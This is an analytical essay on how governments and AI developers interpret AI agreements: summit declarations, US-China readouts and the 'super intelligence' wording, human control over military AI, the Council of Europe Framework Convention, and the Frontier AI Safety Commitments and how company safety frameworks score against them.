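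That comes close to a divergent interpretation but falls short, because Wu stated a principle that China holds and did not claim that the declaration had established it. The declaration also allows approaches to differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks, so Washington could have defended its chip policy without disputing the meaning of any sentence in the text.

The Seoul texts treat safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals without ranking them. A government can therefore cite innovation when it relaxes a safety rule to help its developers, or safety when it tightens the rule. Because governments with opposite policies can both claim to follow the texts, the texts are easy to sign but provide little evidence of a common purpose.

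### Refusal in Paris, signature in New Delhi

The American and British refusal to sign the statement in Paris was an open disagreement, not a divergent interpretation, because neither government had accepted the text. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, and that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A British government spokesperson gave nearly the opposite reason, saying that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

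The British government said it agreed with much of the text but declined to sign, partly because the text was too vague. This runs against the usual logic of constructive ambiguity, in which vague wording makes an agreement easier to sign.

A year later, the United States signed the declaration at New Delhi. During the summit there, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Washington totally rejected global governance of AI. His statement did not contradict the declaration, which relies on voluntary, non-binding initiatives and creates no international authority over AI. The Paris statement, by contrast, had made coordinating international governance one of its priorities. The American position was much the same at both summits, and the New Delhi text was easier to reconcile with it.

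Some ambiguity remains in "cooperation". A government that wants binding international rules can treat voluntary cooperation as a first step towards them, while the United States can treat it as the most that anyone agreed to. This difference could have surfaced in September 2026, when leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump renames AI ‘super intelligence’ as leaders jostle over dangers*, neither the United States nor China endorsed the idea, and President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. But the leaders reportedly argued that AI development could outpace the ability to control it, not that the New Delhi text already committed its signatories to support such measures. The two sides therefore disagreed about what to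 do next rather than about what that text was for.

### Beijing, May 2026

The United States and China held summits in May and September 2026, and each government published its own account of both within days, which allows a closer comparison. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, both governments described their aim as "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither nuclear power has a reason to strike first, but the phrase had a broader sense here. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* describes it as a Chinese phrase that the White House then echoed, meant to cover politics and economics as much as the military balance.

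At the talks on 14 May, Xi defined the phrase as stability with cooperation as the mainstay, competition within proper limits, manageable differences and expectable peace, according to the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He also called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict. The next day the foreign minister, Wang Yi, introduced his own explanation with the words "This is how China understands it", according to the ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). He set a "bottom line" that both sides must respect each other's core interests and abide by the three joint communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982, in which the two governments set out their positions on Taiwan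 and on their relations.

The White House's fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), uses the phrase in a different context. It adds that the relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity" and then turns mostly to trade. China would buy an initial 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year, with the 2026 amount prorated. It calls two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, the "cornerstone" of the agreement. The fact sheet does not mention Taiwan.

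Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, concludes from such comparisons that the two governments meant different things by the phrase. In her view, Washington wanted competition to be manageable enough to produce economic and political gains, while Beijing wanted to change the vocabulary of the relationship and obtain some deference to its interests. On Wang's account, for example, an American arms sale to Taiwan would violate the stability that the presidents had agreed to build, but nothing in the White House's account suggests that the phrase has any bearing on such a sale.

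This is closer to a divergent interpretation than anything at the four summits, because both governments accepted the same words and one of them published a definition with consequences for the other. Wang's explanation resembles an interpretive declaration, in which a signatory to a treaty states how it understands a provision without claiming to change the provision's legal effect. But the White House published no definition of its own. Its fact sheet lists trade deals under a heading, which does not show that the heading means trade, and it neither accepts nor rejects the Chinese explanation. Liu's comparison shows that the two governments had different priorities, but it gives less support to the claim that each had its own worked-out meaning.

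Neither of the two May documents, the Chinese readout of the talks and the American fact sheet, mentions AI. On 19 May, however, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and that their governments would start a dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post. At that point, only the Chinese government had described this understanding.

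### Washington, September 2026

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and this time both governments announced an AI dialogue. The White House published its account late on the last evening in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* quotes at length. Xinhua published China's list of results the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

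| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same in the list of results; Wang Yi adds joint prevention of misuse and abuse |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
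| Term for the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | China respects the American choice of term |

The sentences on the dialogue and the channel are almost identical except for the name of the technology, so officials probably worked from a common draft, which may well have used "AI". On the Monday before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the mechanism would be called the "U.S.-China AI Dialogue" (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*). Trump announced the new term at the United Nations the next day.

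The accounts of the dialogue's purpose differ less obviously, in whether they present it as a proposal or an agreement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the September readout, which has the same title as the one from May, reports Xi's view that the two sides "can" continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Within a few days, after the visit had ended, Wang described this as something the two presidents had agreed, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Yet China's list of eight results mentions only an exchange of views.

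Suppose a criminal group in China uses an American company's model to attack Chinese banks, and Beijing asks Washington to make the company cut the group off. The United States keeps its promise by discussing the request if the dialogue is for exchanging views, but Beijing can reasonably expect some action if the presidents agreed on joint prevention. The channel leaves similar room for disagreement. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents and notifications the channel would carry.

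Trump's statements make the American position harder to identify. Before the talks he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." The claim had some basis, because neither country had endorsed the call for binding measures that week. But Xi asked at the White House that the development of AI stay "always under human control". He did not exactly contradict Trump, since a government can favour human control and still oppose negotiated limits, but his remark hardly suggests that China wanted to leave matters where they were. China's list of results does not mention human control, so Beijing presented it as Xi's position rather than something the summit had settled.

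After the talks, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him as saying, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". The quotation doesn't make clear who "they" are, but if Trump meant the Chinese, he had attributed opposite positions to Beijing within three days. He added that he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI while the United States led. According to Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet, Trump told Xi that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. The outlet gives no source for the remark. Trump may have said both things, one to Xi and the other to American reporters.

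The September summit also added "respect" to the agreed wording in the May fact sheet, so the relationship would now rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Wang again defined the terms. According to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, respect covers territorial integrity and core interests, and fairness includes "not pursuing unilateral absolute advantages". By accepting "respect", the White House gave China's May interpretation some basis in the shared text.

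The definition of fairness bears directly on AI. On the day Wang's definitions appeared, Trump said of the American lead, "we're going to keep it that way". A policy of preserving that lead could be contrary to what the presidents had agreed under the Chinese definition, but not under any ordinary American understanding of fairness between competitors. No Chinese official has made this accusation, so the conflict is an inference from two sets of remarks.

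### The "super intelligence" wording

The dispute over the technology's name is easier to trace. On the morning of 25 September, Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. By that night, the White House fact sheet described this as an agreement between the two leaders to use it.

The next day, the Chinese foreign ministry answered a question about the American readout. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the parties could have further exchanges "to seek consensus in light of how the process may evolve". Another translation, in The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*, says China respects "the US side's wording". The ministry neither confirmed nor denied what Trump had said about Xi. But a government that had adopted a term would have little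 reason to call it the other side's wording, or to say that consensus was still to be sought. A courteous remark by Xi that Trump took for consent would explain both governments' accounts.

Each government used its own term for the technology. According to an Associated Press account in reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία*, the State Department told American diplomats to use "super intelligence" in all communications, while Xi's interpreters continued to say "artificial intelligence". In November, Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen talks still referred to AI.

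This dispute was about whether the two leaders had agreed on a word, so it falls outside the definition of a divergent interpretation, though it could produce one later. The White House uses "superintelligence" as a replacement for "artificial intelligence", which suggests that its SI Dialogue and China's AI Dialogue have the same scope. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. An American official who wanted to narrow the dialogue could use that definition to argue that fraud by ordinary chatbots was never part of it. The argument over the ABM Treaty began similarly, when a new administration appealed to an old definition.

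### Readouts and home audiences

The two governments could have agreed on every point and still published different readouts, because each writes for its own citizens, reporting what will please them and leaving out what will not. Liu notes that the White House wanted purchases to show before the midterm elections, and the title of its May fact sheet was about delivering for American workers and farmers. China's September list includes the arrival of two giant pandas at Zoo Atlanta.

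Later events give the objection considerable support. In May only China announced an AI dialogue, but by September both governments had. Reading the White House's silence in May as a denial would have been wrong, or at least premature. Similarly, the May fact sheet reported an agreement that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon, and the Arms Control Association observed that Chinese statements did not affirm it. In September, China included the point in its list in different terms, saying that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. Silence in a readout is therefore weak evidence of disagreement. It is no better as evidence of agreement, because the May fact sheet reported a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea, and the September one did not indicate whether the two leaders had reaffirmed it.

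The objection is weaker for statements that address the other government, because these involve more than a choice of what to emphasise. The Chinese ministry published its September readout in Chinese, English, French, Spanish and Russian, and a text meant only for citizens at home would not need the translations. Wang defined "strategic stability" and "respect" in terms of what the United States must do. The reply on "super intelligence" responded to a specific American claim without confirming it.

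Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, when the governments were preparing the first exchange under the new dialogue. He said the two sides expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgement firmly in command". This was much nearer to Xi's position in September than to Trump's remark that he was "not looking to open it up". The working officials of the two governments may therefore have been closer on the purpose of the dialogue than their presidents' public statements implied.

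Bessent's remarks on the wider relationship suggest the opposite. He said he wanted a constructive relationship "on the basis of balance and reciprocity", but did not mention "respect" or "fairness", two of the three words that Wang had defined in September. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. A speechwriter may have preferred "balance" because it suits an official who complains about the trade deficit, and the audience was again American. Still, a government that had accepted the Chinese definitions would probably have repeated all three words.

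Policy on AI chips would be better evidence than a speech, which is easy to make. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. If it accepted Wang's definition of fairness, it would have to explain how controls that protect an American lead are compatible with that definition. It has an answer for the trade agreements, because the Board of Trade deals only with "non-sensitive goods", a phrase that Liu takes to exclude advanced chips and AI. That answer does not extend to the general principle. Yet the controls alone do not show how American officials interpret "fairness". Officials may think that the word permits the controls, which would be a divergent interpretation. Or they may think that a phrase in a summit statement has no bearing on export policy, in which case China has attached a definition to words that the United States never regarded as a commitment.

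## What governments have agreed to do

Phrases such as "fairness" and "strategic stability" describe the relationship two governments want, while an obligation specifies what a government may and may not do. Governments have accepted few obligations on AI, and even these leave room to argue about which acts they cover. The United States and China have both spoken of human control over military AI without settling what it rules out. The Framework Convention has detailed rules on whose AI it covers but lets its parties apply them in different ways.

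### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. The next day, Bessent told the American channel CNBC what they had agreed about AI, which the Trump administration calls "SI". The Straits Times quotes him putting it in three ways:

- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
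- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Bessent may have seen no difference between them. He introduced the last with the words "when it says that both sides agree", which could refer to a written text or just be loose speech. If a text exists, neither government has released it. VOA reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. News agencies had to choose which version to lead with, and Reuters opened its report with human involvement in military decisions generally, while the Bloomberg report in Mint opened with a ban on autonomous "major military actions".

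According to *Bessent*, Frudd's (2026) report for The Epoch Times, Trump told a press conference on the day of Bessent's interview that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The Los Angeles Times reported that before the September summit he had written "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Justice Department. The word "joint" suggests a change of policy, at least in how he talked about China. But the quoted remarks do not mention weapons, and the White House did not answer The Epoch Times's request for more detail.

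The published Chinese account is also about AI in general. According to Xinhua's report, as quoted by Rediff, Xi repeated the appeal for human control he had made at the White House in September and proposed joint work to "prevent security risks associated with AI". His words are closer to Trump's guardrails than to Bessent's rule about military decisions.

In the press reports that followed, China neither confirmed nor denied Bessent's version. It had reasons to avoid both, since a denial would have been awkward given its own calls for human control, and a confirmation would have committed it to an American official's wording.

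### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Two years earlier, the two governments had made a narrower written promise. President Joe Biden met Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, and the White House announced that the leaders had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary included the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), a report from the American broadcaster NPR.

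The nuclear statement leaves less room for divergent interpretation than the Shenzhen understanding because it covers a single decision that both sides would recognise, but it still leaves some. Suppose an AI warning system shows that missiles are incoming and that a president has six minutes to respond, and he orders a nuclear strike. A human has made the decision, but he had no other source of information and no time to check, so the other government might doubt that he had much control over it.

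The White House's announcement also contained a broader sentence about developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". That sentence covers every military use of AI, and it is hard to think of an act that a government would admit violated it. Bessent's phrase "any military decisions" is equally broad but sounds like a firm rule.

China published its nuclear promise, so its failure to publish a wider military promise after Shenzhen counts somewhat against Bessent's version. This is not strong evidence, because the White House also left the wider promise out of its written statements, even though it had more reason to publicize what its own treasury secretary called a major achievement.

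### A missile defence that fires by itself

The differences between Bessent's versions matter most for weapons that already exist. For example, a warship's captain who expects an attack might switch the ship's missile defence to automatic. When the radar picks up an incoming missile an hour later, the software identifies it and fires an interceptor within seconds. An officer watching the screen could stop the system, but nobody gives an order to fire.

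If humans must be involved in "any military decisions", this looks like a violation, because firing at a missile is a military decision and the software made it alone. The ship's government could reply that the captain was involved when he switched the system on. But somebody switches on every machine, so under that interpretation the rule would forbid almost nothing.

If the promise concerns only "major military actions", one interception probably doesn't break it, because a single interception is hardly major. Three hundred interceptions in a night might count as major if the outcome of a war depended on them. The version about launching operations is even easier to satisfy, since humans sent the ship to sea. Xi's phrase, "under human control", also seems to allow the system, because the officer could have turned it off.

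Neither government is likely to insist on reading "any military decisions" literally. Both navies have long carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, the American Phalanx and the Chinese Type 730, and a literal reading would require both to change how they defend their ships. An interpreter looking for the two presidents' common intention would therefore reject that reading. Either government could also say that older systems follow fixed rules and are not AI. A dispute is more likely over a weapon that one side wants and the other fears, and each government would then rely on its own definitions.

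### How American policy fills the gap

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. Designers must ensure that every such weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but the directive does not define "appropriate".

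It requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three senior officials to approve them again before the military fields them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Some weapons need no senior review, including systems that work under an operator's supervision to defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects and not at people. The warship's missile defence fits this exemption almost exactly.

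An article in War on the Rocks points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. On this view, the human judgment comes before launch, when someone authorises the use of force. However, a Defense Department official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is hard to accept in the ordinary sense of the phrase, because the directive's definition covers weapons that choose and attack targets after the operator has finished. The War on the Rocks article objects to the term "loop" for this reason. Chinese officials who want to know what Washington means by human involvement could quote either account.

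American plans point towards the looser reading of the Shenzhen understanding. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, which now envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. It adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". If American officials take "major" in the Shenzhen understanding to mean roughly "critical", they can carry on with these plans and believe they are keeping the promise. That would be much harder if the promise covered any military decision.

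The policy may also be changing. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Congress might write the current phrase into law first. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS reports that the bill does not specify what that judgment would look like, so it would give the phrase more force without making it clearer.

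### How Chinese policy fills it

China has approached the problem by describing the weapons it would ban. It did so in a working paper that the CCW GGE (2022) published. This is the Group of Governmental Experts that discusses lethal autonomous weapons under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The paper divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and lists five basic characteristics of the unacceptable kind:

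- a payload sufficient to kill
- no human intervention or control during the whole task
- no way to stop the weapon once it has started
- indiscriminate killing
- uncontrolled evolution, as the weapon learns and changes by itself

The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* argues that China would ban a weapon only if it had all five traits. Other weapons may be highly autonomous if "appropriate" human involvement remains. On that reading, the ban would restrict China very little, since few commanders would want a weapon that killed indiscriminately and could not be stopped.

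The paper could be clearer on this point, because it says that the characteristics "should include but not limited to" the five. Adding more traits would narrow the ban if a weapon must have all of them, but widen it if any one is enough. The phrase "basic characteristics" favours the Lieber Institute's reading, but Chinese diplomats have kept the option of arguing for the other.

The table applies both national policies, and two of Bessent's versions, to four cases. In the second case, the army sends drones to destroy any tank they find in an area where it has no radio contact with them. In the third case, software proposes hundreds of targets a day and an officer approves each one after a few seconds.

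| Case | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | US directive (2023) | Chinese paper (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic missile defence with an officer watching | Forbidden if read literally | Probably allowed | Allowed without senior review | Acceptable, since the officer can stop it |
| Drones that hunt tanks and cannot be recalled | Forbidden if read literally | Depends on the scale of the attack | Allowed after senior review | Acceptable if a banned weapon must have all five traits; unacceptable if one is enough |
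| Software proposes targets and an officer approves each | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, because an operator selects the targets | Acceptable, because a human intervenes |
| AI that attacks computer networks by itself | Forbidden if read literally | Depends on the damage | Outside the directive, which excludes cyber capabilities | Probably acceptable, because it has no lethal payload |

The drones are the most likely source of a dispute. An American commander could say that humans controlled them by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. A Chinese official could answer that humans do not control a weapon they cannot stop. The White House memorandum helps the Chinese side here, because it defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which nobody can do with a drone that is out of contact. But the Chinese official would have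 trouble explaining why his government's paper, on the cumulative reading, leaves such drones off its list of unacceptable weapons.

Every rule in the table allows what the officer who approves targets does. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He also said China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their opponents. A rule that only requires a human to be "involved" may do little to prevent such reliance, however the two governments interpret it.

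Neither policy shows how the two presidents understood their own agreement. Bessent did not refer to Directive 3000.09 in the published extracts of his interview, and Xi did not refer to the 2022 paper in Xinhua's quoted account. Officials on each side would probably start from the definitions they already use. Before a crisis, the two governments could still ask each other how they understand the agreement. In September they agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and, according to CBS News, to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

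### Wider texts on military AI

Many governments have endorsed general statements about military AI, but the United States and China have seldom endorsed the same one. The American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, of 2023, has more than 50 endorsers, but China is not one of them. An early draft asked states to keep human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version did not. At a separate series of summits on military AI, the United States and China both supported a call to action at The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the next text in Seoul in 2024. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending the summit at A Coruña in Spain endorsed its declaration, and the United States and China did not.

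The UN expert group has made more progress on definitions. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that the group agreed this year on a description of lethal autonomous weapons that largely follows the American one. The description includes the condition that such a weapon engages a target "in a way that results in loss of life". This would exclude the warship's interceptor, since destroying an incoming missile kills nobody. If Washington and Beijing adopted this wording for their own understanding, they would settle the missile-defence case, but they would still have to decide which of the remaining weapons to forbid.

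*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) finds that most policymakers and scholars accept the need for "context-appropriate human judgment", even where it is unclear what they have agreed to in practice. Some would allow a person to exercise that judgment before a weapon is deployed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also argues that there is still no common understanding of "autonomous weapons".

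Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, the parties to the UN weapons convention agreed in Geneva to work out an international instrument on autonomous weapons within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The expert group will recommend whether it should be. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

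The American position in Geneva is consistent with Bessent's account, because a government can accept a political promise to one rival while refusing a treaty with 127 other states. But it suggests that Washington regards the Shenzhen understanding as a policy statement it may later revise. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing for more autonomy. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Such a command could keep humans in charge of every major operation, but it would have difficulty involving them in every decision.

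### Private companies under the Framework Convention

The Framework Convention will not settle any of these questions about weapons, because Article 3 excludes matters of national defence. The article's rules on companies also give governments considerable freedom, but there the options are explicit.

Each party must apply the convention to AI that public authorities use, and to AI that private actors use on their behalf. The duty is looser for other private actors. A party must "address risks and impacts" from their AI in a way that conforms with the convention's object and purpose. It can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to these actors or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration later.

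This was a compromise between American negotiators, who wanted to keep private companies largely out of the treaty, and the European Commission, which wanted them included. The negotiators wrote both positions into the article, whereas the drafters of Resolution 242 used a vague word to hide their disagreement.

Suppose two countries, C and D, have ratified the convention, and private employers in both use the same firm's software to sort job applications. C has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to companies. Its parliament requires employers to tell applicants when AI has assessed them, keep records and give applicants a way to complain. D has chosen other measures, relying on its existing law against discrimination, guidance from its labour ministry and a voluntary code for recruiters. An applicant whom the software rejects may never learn in D that AI assessed her, though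 she would in C.

Both countries can be complying with the treaty. C's officials might think D's approach is weak, but they would agree that the treaty allows it. This is permitted variation rather than divergent interpretation, because neither side thinks the other has violated the treaty. A state no longer has this choice when it is the employer. If D's police force used the same software to choose recruits, D would have to apply the treaty itself, even if it hired the firm to run the process.

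Of the real signatories, Norway has declared that it will follow C's route, and Ukraine that it will follow D's. The EU already regulates companies through its AI Act, so in practice it is closer to Norway's position. Norway and Ukraine have each used an option that the provision gives to every party, so their declarations are not reservations, which are statements by which a state excludes or changes a provision for itself.

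A declaration also makes conduct easier to judge, because C then knows which standard to hold D to, although C may still dispute whether D meets it. Without a declaration, C could not tell whether D had deliberately taken the looser route or misunderstood the treaty. The convention's reporting duties should eventually provide more detail on what each party does.

Countries can interpret the word "appropriate" differently and so disagree about whether the same conduct complies with the treaty. If D repealed its discrimination law and kept only the voluntary code, which no recruiter has joined, C could say that D was no longer addressing the risks. D could answer that the treaty allows measures other than legislation. Both could cite the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, which accepts voluntary measures but also explains that addressing a risk means more than acknowledging it. C would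 seem to have the better argument, because a code without members changes nothing for applicants.

### National security, defence and research

Article 3 treats national security and national defence differently. A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, so it may choose whether to apply the convention to its intelligence services. Any activities it exempts must still respect international law, including human rights obligations, and the country's democratic institutions. National defence is outside the convention's scope.

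The security exemption is the most likely source of serious disagreement, because the article does not define "national security interests" and governments tend to define them broadly. Suppose the police in both C and D use facial recognition to identify people at a protest. C treats this as ordinary policing and applies the convention. D says that a foreign government organised the protest, so the exemption applies. Under the Explanatory Report, ordinary law enforcement stays within the treaty unless national security interests are at stake, which gives C a reason to ask for evidence. But D holds that evidence and may say it is secret. C could then be unable to tell whether D is applying the exemption in good faith.

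The boundary of defence is also uncertain, because armies increasingly use the same models as everyone else. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the June memorandum reports that eight leading AI companies agreed in May 2026 to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks. Under the convention, a military version of such a model would be a defence matter and a hospital's version would not. It is less clear whether the convention would cover tests of the underlying model before either customer receives it. One party might exclude the tests because the army paid for them, while another might include them because the public will use the same model. The Pentagon's arrangements only illustrate the question for now, since the United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

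Another clause excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A and B could again disagree about the untested model in A's laboratory, with A saying that it is still in development and B saying that A has made it available to everyone who works there. If the laboratory used the model to decide which employees to dismiss, A would have the weaker case even on its own reading, because that use would already affect people's rights.

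## What AI developers have agreed to do

Companies cannot join the Framework Convention. Their main international promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They included Google, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI in China. Others had joined by February 2025, according to the pledge's official web page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

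### The words of the Seoul pledge

AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the eight numbered paragraphs of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it manages severe risks, before the Paris summit of February 2025. Paragraphs I to IV cover how the company will assess those risks, at what thresholds it would find them intolerable, how it will stay below those thresholds, and what it will do if it reaches them. Paragraphs V and VI cover investment and internal responsibilities, and VII and VIII cover what the company tells outsiders.

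Paragraph IV contains the firmest promise. "In the extreme", the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply mitigations to keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it also decides how strict the promise is. Several other phrases give companies similar discretion.

| Words | Reading that asks less | Reading that asks more |
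|---|---|---|
| Frontier models "match or exceed" the most advanced ones (definitions) | Only the best models of the moment | Any model close to the leaders |
| "Thresholds" (II) | A line wherever the company chooses | A line that an outsider could check |
| "As appropriate" (I, II and VII) | When the company sees a benefit | When a careful developer would do it |
| "Home governments" (I, II and VII) | The government where the parent company has its headquarters | Also the government where the laboratory is |
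| "Cannot be applied" (IV) | No mitigation exists | The company has none that works in time |
| "How, if at all" (VIII) | One general account of the role of outsiders | An account for each model |

Whether the pledge applies to a model depends on the definition of frontier AI. In 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini, also made by OpenAI, did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI may not have had the Seoul text in mind, but the Seoul definition supports its argument. Read that strictly, however, the definition would also exempt every product of a company a few months behind its rivals, even if that company had signed the pledge.

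The pledge uses the phrase "as appropriate" four times. Companies must assess risks before they deploy a model, but they need to do so before and during training only "as appropriate". *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) discusses what companies should disclose under this wording. The pledge sets no standard for when testing is appropriate, so developers could reach different conclusions. One might run no tests until the end of a six-month training run, on the grounds that a half-trained model reveals little. Another that tested every two weeks might consider this reckless, since thieves could steal a dangerous model before anyone deployed it.

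Under paragraph II, companies should explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations and take advice from "trusted actors". They may base the thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use it, or other factors. Two companies could therefore follow the paragraph in good faith and set thresholds that have almost nothing in common.

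### Where five developers draw the line

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the French non-profit SaferAI, compared the frameworks of the twelve signatories that had published one. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had produced similar documents, according to *Common Elements* (2025), an earlier comparison by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models. The six missing frameworks are the clearest breaches of the pledge, because a promise to publish by a certain date cannot be read as allowing a company to publish nothing.

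Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two more checked the results for consistency. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

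The table gives five companies' definitions of an intolerable risk. Four are worded as Stelling and colleagues quoted them in 2025. Anthropic's comes from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, but its score is for the May 2025 policy.

| Developer | What it treats as intolerable | What it will do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No figure for harm. One threshold is AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain its present protections against such weapons; delay its most capable models in two situations only | 34% |
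| OpenAI | Death or grave injury to thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Halt further development" at its critical thresholds, with no promise to withdraw a model already in use | 33% |
| Meta | Listed outcomes, such as AI that breaks into a well-defended corporate network without human help | Stop development if mitigations fail, provided the model would "uniquely enable" the outcome | 21% |
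| Google DeepMind | Capability levels that carry a "heightened risk of severe harm", which it does not define | Apply safeguards from a list of possible ones; no clear commitment to halt | 20% |
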